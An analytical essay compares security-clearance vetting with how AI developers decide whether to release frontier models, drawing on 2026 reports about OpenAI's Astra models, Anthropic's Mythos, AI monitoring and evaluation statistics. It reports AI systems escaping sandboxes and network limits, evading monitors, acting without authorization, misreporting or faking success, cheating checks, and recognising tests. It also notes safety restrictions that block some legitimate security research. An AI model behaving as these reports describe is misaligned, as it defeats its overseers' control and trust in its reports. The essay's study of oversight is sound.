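OpenAI treated uncertainty about a model's abilities as a reason to hold it back. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out critical abilities in Astra. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it gathered evidence and strengthened its safeguards, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra met the threshold for critical abilities.

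Part of that evidence was Astra's perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. Astra did far better on it than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two unreported flaws during the test. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the underlying computer.

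### GPT-6 Astra: released with restrictions

OpenAI considered two ways Astra could cause severe harm. A malicious user could direct it to attack someone, or the model could take a harmful action that nobody had authorized.

OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests and limited who could use its most advanced hacking abilities, to guard against malicious users. A small group of testers got access first, and Daybreak Blue, a program for defensive security work, was to follow. In tests that used tricks to get around the model's rules, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in 12 still got through, which helps explain why OpenAI also added monitoring and treated accounts it considered risky more strictly.

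To test whether Astra would act without authorization, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Astra never tried to cheat this way, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 percent of the tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as its predecessor.

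The UK AI Security Institute got a less reassuring result when it tested Astra before release in simulated scenarios where the model could attack software that other people's systems depend on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute had switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards, but OpenAI's own cheating test also ran without them, so their absence does not explain why the two tests gave different results. The tests created different opportunities for misconduct, and good behavior in one may not carry over to the other.

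OpenAI released Astra on September 3 with a system that monitors its reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools and stops it if something looks unauthorized. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when researchers told it to. The release therefore relied partly on a safeguard that seems to be weakening, although OpenAI had found this mostly in tests where it told the model to hide.

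### GPT-6.1 Astra: shelved as unreliable

OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but withheld it over safety concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", as quoted in Rai's (2026) *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain also faulted how the model reported its work to users. In some tests it carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* stresses that the problem was not simply that the model was more powerful.

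These failings may partly result from an improvement. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and Jain said it was hard to make a model push through obstacles but stay within its limits. The obstacles an employee faces include both broken tools and rules, and a model that has learned to get past broken tools may treat rules the same way.

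An employee who used computer systems without permission and then misreported it would raise concerns under two of the 13 clearance guidelines, those on use of information technology and personal conduct. Unlike an adjudicator, who would be judging real misconduct, OpenAI was judging behavior in tests. Jain's published remarks don't include how often the model overstepped or how often would have been acceptable, so outsiders can't tell how strict OpenAI's standard was.

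OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how far a model acts as its developer intends), but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting" its work. Poor reporting was one of the grounds for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have judged the fault milder this time, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show whether the new model is better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

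GPT-6.2 is also better at hacking. In one test it ran code of its choosing on the target in 53.5 percent of attempts, up from 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). OpenAI tightened the default restrictions and acknowledged that this blocks some legitimate research and makes the model less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The restrictions therefore produce false positives that affect honest users.

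### Too capable or too unreliable

When a developer withholds a model because of what it can do, the model is more like a classified file than an applicant for a clearance, since agencies don't refuse people clearances for being too good at their jobs. The model's users are like the people who want to read the file. OpenAI decides which security researchers to trust with Astra's full abilities, approves them for a particular use, and monitors them. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws on its own. In April 2026 it gave the model to a small set of cybersecurity partners and said it did not plan a general release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026).

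A perfectly obedient model could be refused release on this ground, because it would also obey an attacker. The GPT-6.1 Astra decision instead concerned how the model itself would behave once it had access to users' files and tools. Only this second kind of refusal resembles refusing someone a clearance.

The two grounds still affect each other. The decision rule for clearances weighs the probability of betrayal and the loss it would cause against the harm of a wrongful refusal. A model's unreliability raises the probability, and its hacking ability raises the loss. Suppose a developer can tolerate a 1 percent chance of serious unauthorized action by a model. If a more skilled version could do ten times as much damage, the tolerable chance falls to about 0.1 percent. A new model that is better at hacking but no more reliable than its predecessor can therefore be unfit for access that the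 predecessor could safely have. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it wants a very high standard of alignment for models with Astra's abilities.

### Withholding autonomy

A developer can release a model and still limit what it does alone. If OpenAI's monitor pauses Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For business customers who reach the model through their own software, the task stops with no option to review the action and continue. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, especially long tasks.

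OpenAI has also taken autonomy away from unreleased models. On September 20 a research model in training, which was not GPT-6.1 Astra, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI stopped that run in response to something the model had done outside any simulation. But it also paused training, testing and tool use for its other most capable models, which had not done the same thing, because it feared they might. It later resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

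A model that is refused release may still have access to sensitive systems, because developers usually use their newest models inside the company first. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models often have access to the company's code, security controls and training systems, so a model that isn't fit for customers may already be in use where it could do more damage. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment check that can block even internal use.

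### What personnel security can lend

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) sorts security measures into those taken before an organization grants trust (pre-trust), those taken after (in-trust), and foundations such as governance and culture. OpenAI's practice fits this scheme fairly well. Its evaluations are pre-trust measures, its monitoring is an in-trust measure, and its Preparedness Framework is part of the foundations.

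Personnel screening fits AI systems worst at the stage before trust is granted, where Martin and Mercer find only loose analogues for the usual checks on a job applicant. Psychological assessment is also hard to apply to AI. In people, traits such as narcissism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behavior, but attempts to measure the "personality" of language models have had patchy results, partly because a model's behavior depends so much on its instructions.

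They also doubt that "benign intentions", one of four qualities that make a person trustworthy, applies clearly to an AI system. The other three, integrity, competence and consistency, apply more clearly. The doubt about intentions matters because much of a clearance decision is about loyalty. An adjudicator wants to know whose side a person would take under pressure, while a developer may only be able to establish how consistently a model follows its instructions.

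Accountability is another gap. An employee who sells secrets can go to prison, and fear of prison presumably keeps some people honest. Martin and Mercer write that it is unclear whether an AI system can meaningfully answer for its actions, or who should answer instead. As a counterpart to deterrence, they suggest discouraging outsiders who might plant or manipulate an AI insider, but this would not address a model that misbehaves without outside help.

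In-trust measures have closer counterparts. Software that flags unusual behavior by employees can do the same for AI systems, and models from different vendors can check one another's work, much as colleagues notice when someone is acting strangely. Such checks are needed because a model can change after deployment. New data may alter its behavior, an attacker may give it harmful instructions, or well-meaning developers may gradually edit its prompts until it no longer behaves as it did in testing. Martin and Mercer warn that an upgrade can introduce new risks if it gets less scrutiny than the original system. They also warn of "privilege creep", in which people keep old access rights as they gain new ones. They think AI systems may also accumulate access, for instance by persuading a manager that they need it.

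### Are AI and human insiders "functionally indistinguishable"?

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) goes further and argues that the potential insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. The memorandum, published in June by Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, gives two reasons. AI models now have privileged access, including to classified US military networks, and they are increasingly able to act on their own against the wishes of the organization that uses them. In laboratory tests, models have sabotaged work, attempted blackmail and lied to their overseers.

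The claim is most convincing about the harm, because a leaked file does the same damage whether a clerk or a model leaked it. The US government's definition of insider risk covers harm an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so an agency can treat a model as a risk without deciding whether it intends anything.

Cleared people and AI models can cause the same kinds of harm without being equally likely to do so. Known spying by cleared Americans amounts to less than one case per million people a year, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI models at work. Pistillo and colleagues caution that a model that misbehaves in adversarial tests will not necessarily misbehave once deployed. They also suggest that AI models may pose a higher risk than people, because existing security programs were designed for people.

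Copies of one model may also be more likely than people to make the same mistake together. Suppose an agency has 1,000 clerks, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of mishandling a certain kind of file. It can expect about one mistake, and a mass failure is practically impossible. If it instead uses 1,000 copies of one model, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy mishandle the file, the average is still one mistake, but the agency will usually see none and once in a thousand times will see 1,000. Real copies get different instructions and would not all behave alike, but they have more in common than 1,000 clerks do.

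Pistillo and colleagues want the government to adapt the security clearance guidelines to AI models. The guidelines on honesty, protected information and computer use would carry over fairly easily because they concern conduct. Those on debt, alcohol, drugs and sexual behavior would not apply. Foreign influence could matter, but an adjudicator would have to look for tampering with the model instead of relatives abroad.

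Their recommendations do not depend on the two risks being identical. They want agencies to test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and keep adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring fail. They also want security programs to define in advance which behavior would lead a model to lose its access, and to have procedures for containing the model, revoking its authority and formally reviewing the case. Apollo stands to benefit from the first proposal because it tests models, including GPT-6 Astra. Testing in each setting is still sensible, because a model that can safely summarize public reports may be dangerous when administering a classified network.

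Defined grounds for disqualification would make it easier to check a decision like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. But a developer could train a model to just avoid meeting them, as an applicant could keep their debts just under a published limit.

### Clearance and release compared

| | Security clearance | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | One person | One version of a model, which can run as many copies |
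| Evidence | Questionnaire, background investigation, sometimes a polygraph | Tests of ability and behavior by the developer and outsiders, and experience of internal use |
| Decider | A government adjudicator, or a judge in some contested cases | The developer |
| Standard of doubt | Officials resolve doubt in favor of national security | At OpenAI, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
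| Renewal | Continuous vetting | Monitoring in use, and new tests for each version |
| Appeal | A written reply, usually a hearing or personal appearance, and an appeal | None for the model, but the developer can change it and decide again |

Outsiders contribute evidence about AI models but don't make the decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but OpenAI decided whether to release the model. Renewal consists partly of updating the tests. According to OpenAI's change log (2026), the company added Astra's results on revised alignment tests on September 22, 19 days after the model's release. For appeals, the closest counterpart to an applicant refused clearance is a company whose customer rejects its model, as happened to Anthropic when the Pentagon excluded Claude.

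In a contractor's clearance hearing, the applicant has the final burden of persuading the judge. Delaney and colleagues want AI developers to bear a similar burden. Whenever developers start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, they would have to argue why it is safe to deploy. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on the most advanced models, impose part of this burden. They require developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, review whether their safeguards are adequate before deploying a model, and report regularly on the risks of internal use.

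Neither law sets a minimum standard for the plan, so a regulator enforcing either one could establish only whether a company had followed its own plan, however weak. The burden of proof is on the developer, but the developer usually also decides whether it has met that burden. Its incentives are nearly the opposite of those of a clearance official, for whom refusing is the safer choice. A developer that holds back a finished model loses sales and may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, though it had been willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so commercial pressure does not always lead to release.

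## Do the error rates of human screening carry over to AI evaluations?

A developer that judges its own model needs to know how often its tests are wrong. Researchers have measured the errors of human screening for decades, but their figures are for a different problem, which is finding the few applicants among thousands who will betray an agency. A developer usually has a single model to judge, and wants to know how often it will misbehave over millions of tasks.

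### How common is the behavior?

The known rate of espionage among cleared Americans is below one in a million a year. AI models break rules at work far more often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, AI systems that write and change software largely on their own. About 2 percent of sessions, or roughly 170, included severe cases of evading a monitor, and about as many included severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents merged code into a project's main version without authorization, or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work.

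The two rates are hard to compare because one is measured in people per year and the other in sessions. Merging code without permission is also closer to a minor security infraction, which almost everyone with a clearance has reportedly committed, than to selling secrets. Still, a developer can use its own logs to measure a fault that occurs in 2 percent of sessions, while no agency knows its base rate of espionage.

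Nobody knows the base rate of serious misbehavior by models either. The UK AI Security Institute tested four Anthropic models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, and found no unprompted sabotage of safety research. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times it ran the tests.

### What a clean record proves

No agency can put an applicant through 3,000 careers, but a developer can run a model 3,000 times and start it afresh each time. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of *n* clean runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

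(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures the bound allows in a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, so a model with 3,000 clean runs may never fail. But its developer can't rule out a rate that would produce about 1,000 failures in a million tasks. To lower that limit to one in a million, the developer would need about 3 million clean runs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) use the same arithmetic in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* They tested OpenAI models on about 100,000 conversations, enough for a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault at least once if it occurs in 0.003 percent of conversations.

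A single failure in 3,000 runs raises the bound only from 0.1 percent to about 0.16 percent. A rule that released every model with no failures and refused every model with one would therefore lead to opposite decisions on very similar evidence, unless the failure itself was alarming.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a clean record on one test. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra 0 percent. Astra is clearly better on this test, but with no failures observed, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be about 3 percent after 100 runs and 0.3 percent after 1,000. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its system card that the absence of observed failures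 does not establish reliability across settings.

The runs also have to differ from one another. Suppose a model always fails in one kind of situation in a thousand and never fails otherwise. A developer who picks 30 situations at random and runs each 100 times has a 97 percent chance of missing the fault. If the developer instead uses the same total of 3,000 runs to test 3,000 random situations once each, the chance of missing it is only 5 percent.

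Even 3,000 varied runs support the bound only if the tests resemble the work the model will do after release.

### Can a model tell a test from real use?

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is the main reason to doubt that assumption. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, a clean test record may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

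Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how well OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could tell tests from real use. They gave transcripts of the model's work to separate copies of it and asked the copies to classify each one. The copies classified at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from each group of standard tests as tests, but misclassified only 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests.

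A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility during a task. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for explicit statements that it was being evaluated. They found such statements in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming (secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend) and in 0.018 percent of real conversations.

Developers' 2026 system cards contain similar findings:

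- According to Anthropic, Sonnet 5 mentions that it may be in a test significantly more often than earlier models did.
- In Mythos 5, Anthropic found "significant" rates of evaluation awareness that the model did not always put into words.
- *Section 4a*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, gives a figure of about 29 percent of audit transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test.
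- For GPT-6 Astra, Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 percent of samples at high reasoning effort.

These percentages come from different tests and measurement methods, so they do not form a trend. A falling percentage could also mislead. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's finding that this model mentioned being aware of a test less often than its predecessor did, although further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

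In the worst case, a model's awareness of being tested makes most of the evidence useless. If a model recognized 99 percent of 3,000 clean runs as tests, and its behavior in those runs revealed nothing about its behavior in real use, only the other 30 runs would count as evidence. The upper bound would rise from 0.1 percent to about 10 percent.

Evaluations probably still provide some evidence about most faults even when a model recognizes that it is being tested. Job applicants know when they are taking an integrity test, yet their scores still predict misconduct better than chance. A model may also behave the same way whether or not it recognizes a test. To find out how much this awareness affects the results, a developer has to compare them with the model's behavior after release.

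### Do test results match behavior after release?

Few AI evaluations have had their scores compared with how models behave in deployment. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) scores models on 37 behaviors but leaves it to future research to test whether those scores match incident reports and user complaints. Polygraph screening also lacked a comparison with real-world outcomes in 2003.

Williams and colleagues made the comparison for four releases of ChatGPT models, analyzing about 1.3 million conversations in total. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. AI graders then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior in the replies. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same graders on its real conversations.

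In 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, these simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change 12 times. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the correct direction 7 times, about as often as a coin toss would. The simulations also mostly avoided evaluation awareness, because GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones.

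The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive, and for GPT-5.4 they were no better overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer with a limit of 10 per 100,000 would have released the model based on that forecast, and the real rate would have been more than three times the limit. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

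Outsiders can't see private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll tried the method on a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. About 95 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. But for the six kinds of misbehavior most tied to agents, such as lying about tools or misrepresenting finished work, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest. Forecasts are therefore least accurate for the work in which a model has the most autonomy. All of these researchers work for OpenAI and were judging its models, although they registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes.

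A model's behavior also depends on the software and instructions around it. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) compared three leading models in four such setups. A setup designed to help users check answers raised one model's score to the maximum but left another's unchanged. Evaluating a model apart from its setup is similar to an employer assessing a person without considering the job.

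*Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that monitors agents at work on a much larger scale. It has analyzed a million coding tasks and refers suspicious ones to people. Most of the flagged events came from agents that misread a request or were too eager to complete it, without adversarial intent. This is useful evidence about why agents misbehave, but the paper gives no rate of misbehavior and does not compare the events with earlier test results, so it can't show whether the tests would have predicted them.

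Even a developer's own logs may be incomplete. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a pilot assessment by METR, an AI evaluation organization. The assessment found that Anthropic's internal monitoring covered only traffic from its coding tool and missed all calls to subagents, the helper models that an agent starts. Developers don't disclose what share of their internal agents' activity they monitor. If unmonitored agents behave worse than monitored ones, the recorded rate of misbehavior will be too low.

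### Is looking inside a model better than a polygraph?

A polygraph examiner can only infer deception from the body's reactions, whereas an AI developer can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and examine activity inside the model, a method called interpretability. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. According to *Section 4a*, researchers regularly found internal signs of rule violation and concealment in Mythos Preview when its written reasoning showed none.

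Researchers can look for patterns inside a model, and no employer has comparable evidence about an applicant. But researchers still have to decide what those patterns mean, and they need cases with known answers to measure how often they are wrong. The polygraph studies had the same problem, because it was hard to establish who was really lying.

A model's written reasoning may also help less than one would expect. In an experiment with public chats, Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders, and the average error in forecasting misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning seems to matter more for subtler faults. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors in forecasting concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without it.

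This evidence is also getting harder to use. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's reasoning is much less revealing than its predecessor's, and Forkast adds that monitoring Astra's actions alone works better than it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. Employers also have to rely mainly on what people do, so the two kinds of screening may be becoming more alike in this respect.

### One decision and many copies

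A wrong release puts the same flaw into every copy of a model. That weakens the usual protection of having one worker check another. If each of two checkers misses a problem with probability *p*, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, then

chance that both miss it = *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*).

If two checkers each miss 1 percent of problems independently, both will miss one problem in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about one in 200, which is 50 times as many. If they always miss the same problems, the second checker adds nothing.

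Nobody has measured this correlation well for AI models in general, but it is a reason to distrust some evaluations. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that most of the models that helped judge Opus 4.8 came from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

An experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that copies of the same model can behave differently. Researchers set 100 agents to work on mathematical problems and told them not to cheat. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) reports that all 100 ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. One agent found a flaw in the automatic checking, and others learned of it from shared work and messages. Fourteen percent of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating, according to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026). The copies were not independent, however,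 because one agent's discovery led others to cheat.

One advantage of identical copies is that a developer who finds and fixes a flaw in one can fix the rest by replacing the model. An agency that catches a spy, by contrast, learns very little about its other employees.

### False alarms and refused models

Developers publish little about how often they wrongly flag good behavior, but researchers report this rate for some monitors. *SEABench* (2026) describes a monitor that read the reasoning of agents running on the model Kimi K2.5. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs (70.9 percent) and wrongly flagged 9.7 percent of the harmless ones. About 40 percent of the outputs in that sample were harmful, so about 84 percent of the flags were correct.

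Harmful outputs would presumably be much rarer in deployment. If they made up 1 in 1,000 of a million tasks, the same monitor would catch 709 of them and flag almost 97,000 harmless ones. Fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct, which is nearly as bad as the polygraph at its strict cut-off. But a false alarm does less harm here, because a reviewer can read a log without damaging anyone's career. Clearing the false alarms would take about 8,000 hours at five minutes each.

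A wrongly refused model is a different kind of false alarm. Developers have openly withheld so few models that nobody can calculate how often they were wrong to do so. But a developer can learn more about a refused model than an agency can about a refused applicant, because it can keep using the model internally or give it to a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Internal use can last for months. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launch.

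In a trial of 100,000 tasks, a developer would probably see any fault that occurs more often than about once in 33,000 tasks, but an agency that cleared borderline applicants as a trial would probably see no spies.

A trial with live tools could cause the harm it is meant to detect. Williams and colleagues have tried to avoid this by having another model imitate the tools' responses. They started from about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff and gave the imitating model past records, copies of the code, and read-only access to some services. When a model had to pick the real session from pairs of one real and one simulated session, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

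Even a large, realistic trial can miss a rare disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Employees in a limited trial may also make different requests than the public would, or notice problems the public would miss.

### Which figures and lessons carry over?

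None of the human error rates carries over. The polygraph's accuracy index describes how human bodies react to questions. An integrity test's validity coefficient measures how closely differences in applicants' scores match differences in their later conduct, so it can't give the failure rate of one model. A developer could calculate such a coefficient across many models, but would need a new one for each test and kind of work.

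The formula for positive predictive value does carry over, as the monitor's false alarms show. So does the difficulty of using common offenses to predict rare ones. Sheahan and Carroll had a model judge how often 15 leading models misbehaved in ordinary public chats. Eleven of those models also had published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that puts models into invented high-stakes situations, and their rankings on the two measures were almost identical (rank correlation 0.973). Minor faults might therefore be a good guide to dangerous ones, but Sheahan and Carroll point out that Petri's overall scores may also mostly reflect ordinary faults, in which case the correlation is weak evidence about dangerous ones. An agency that used mishandled documents to predict espionage would face the same doubt.

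The case for checking again after approval is stronger for some AI agents than for people. The agents in *SEABench* can change their own tools and skills as they work. They kept to safety boundaries in 40 percent of the recorded runs before such changes and in 25 percent afterward. An employee of an American contractor updates the security questionnaire every five years, but an agent like this may need a new test whenever it changes itself.

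## Do the justifications and the procedural rights carry over to AI systems?

An employer that revokes a worker's access after a bad retest result owes her an explanation, but a developer that does the same to an AI agent may owe the agent nothing. That would remove the main objection to restricting access based on predicted behavior. However, a mistaken decision can still do great harm to the people who make and use the agent, and the people who judge it can still have bad motives.

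### The five justifications

Agencies defend refusals by pointing out that nobody has a right to a clearance. That argument applies even more clearly to a model, which has no livelihood. The developer has a better claim than the model. Judge Rita Lin ruled on the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She accepted that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes, but held that Anthropic had a legally protected interest in being considered for federal work like any other company. A developer is therefore in much the same position as a human applicant, with no right to the job but some protection against losing it for a bad reason.

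Agencies also argue that a refusal is not a punishment. This is trivially true for a model without interests, because nothing could punish it. The argument matters only for the developer, whose other customers may hear that a government has called its product dangerous.

The argument from consent fails for the model, which did not apply for anything. Its developer chose the training and offered the model for the job, so any consent is the developer's. This makes some refusals fairer, because a developer can change most of what counts against a model, including its training data and the tools it can use, whereas the man with relatives in Iran could not move his mother out of the regime's reach.

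The claim that the assessors know best is weaker for AI systems. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, and they can discover more of their own mistakes than a clearance agency can. But they also sell the models, whereas a clearance official earns nothing by passing an applicant. Martin and Mercer note that technology companies fund a large share of AI safety research, and compare this to tobacco companies' past sponsorship of research on smoking.

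The argument from grave harm can be stronger or weaker for AI systems than for people. Refusing is better when the chance of betrayal exceeds *C*/(*C* + *L*), where *C* is the cost of a wrongful refusal and *L* is the loss from a betrayal. For the trained employee whose wrongful removal would cost $200,000 and whose betrayal would cost $20 million, the threshold was about 1 percent. If $150,000 of the $200,000 is her own loss, a model without interests in the same job would have no such loss, and the threshold would fall to about 0.25 percent. But a developer that withholds a model from a million people, each of whom would have gained $50 from it, imposes a cost of $50 million. The threshold would then be 1 percent only if a betrayal would cause a loss of about $5 billion.

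The official must still show that the refused candidate is riskier than its replacement. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the only remaining reason to prefer a rival was doubt about the company's own trustworthiness.

### Who is harmed by a mistaken refusal?

When a developer wrongly withholds its own model, most of the harm falls on people who will never know about it, such as those at a hospital whose software has a flaw the model would have found. None of them can appeal, and few would have enough at stake to try. But if a customer wrongly refuses a model, the developer has a reason to contest the decision and the money to do so. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would have cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone.

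The size of that harm is disputed. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute. The D.C. Circuit, which ruled for the Pentagon, doubted that the exclusion had done special damage to Anthropic's reputation, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence because the company was growing at a time when she had already blocked the measures before her. A high valuation also doesn't show what the company would have been worth without the exclusion.

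Refusing a model can also hurt the organization that refuses it. After the exclusion, the government kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, and Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

### Could a refusal wrong the system itself?

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo et al., 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future. Robust agency here means roughly the ability to set and pursue goals through one's own beliefs, desires and planning. Either property might be enough to give a system interests that matter morally. The paper does not claim that any existing system has either property. It asks companies to acknowledge the issue, assess their models for signs of both properties, and prepare policies for treating models with appropriate concern.

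Critics dispute the claim about consciousness in particular. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on being alive, so better computing alone is unlikely to produce it. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, calls research on model welfare premature and dangerous in *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person* (2025), partly because it encourages people to campaign for rights for machines that only seem conscious. Martin and Mercer also write that language models lack consciousness or self-awareness "in the human sense".

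Seth's argument doesn't rebut the claim about agency, which could be true of a system that feels nothing. But many philosophers doubt that a system can have interests if nothing is ever good or bad from its point of view. Suleyman is right that mistaken concern does harm, though Long, Sebo and colleagues also warned against it. Assessing models seems a sensible way to avoid mistakes in either direction.

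*Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (2025) bears more directly on gatekeeping. In it, Long, Sebo and Sims point out that developers constrain, watch, deceive and alter their models for safety, and that doing the same to people would raise serious ethical questions. They conclude that there is a moderately strong tension between AI safety and AI welfare.

Refusing a system a role seems one of the milder items on such a list. If a developer decides not to release a model, the copies that would have served customers never run, and most people don't think that someone who never exists has been wronged. If the work would have been unpleasant for the copies, the refusal may even have spared them. Limiting the autonomy of a copy that is already running is different, because it might frustrate something the system wants. But an employee who needs her manager's approval for a large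 payment has no serious complaint if there is a good reason for the rule. Similarly, a system with interests would probably have a serious complaint if someone restricted it carelessly or out of spite, but not if there were a good reason.

Retraining looks more serious. An agency that refuses an applicant doesn't rewrite her personality and invite her to apply again, but developers routinely do something like that to AI systems. If a system had interests, retraining it might be worse than turning it down. A developer can also keep a refused model and reconsider later. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it will keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has released to the public.

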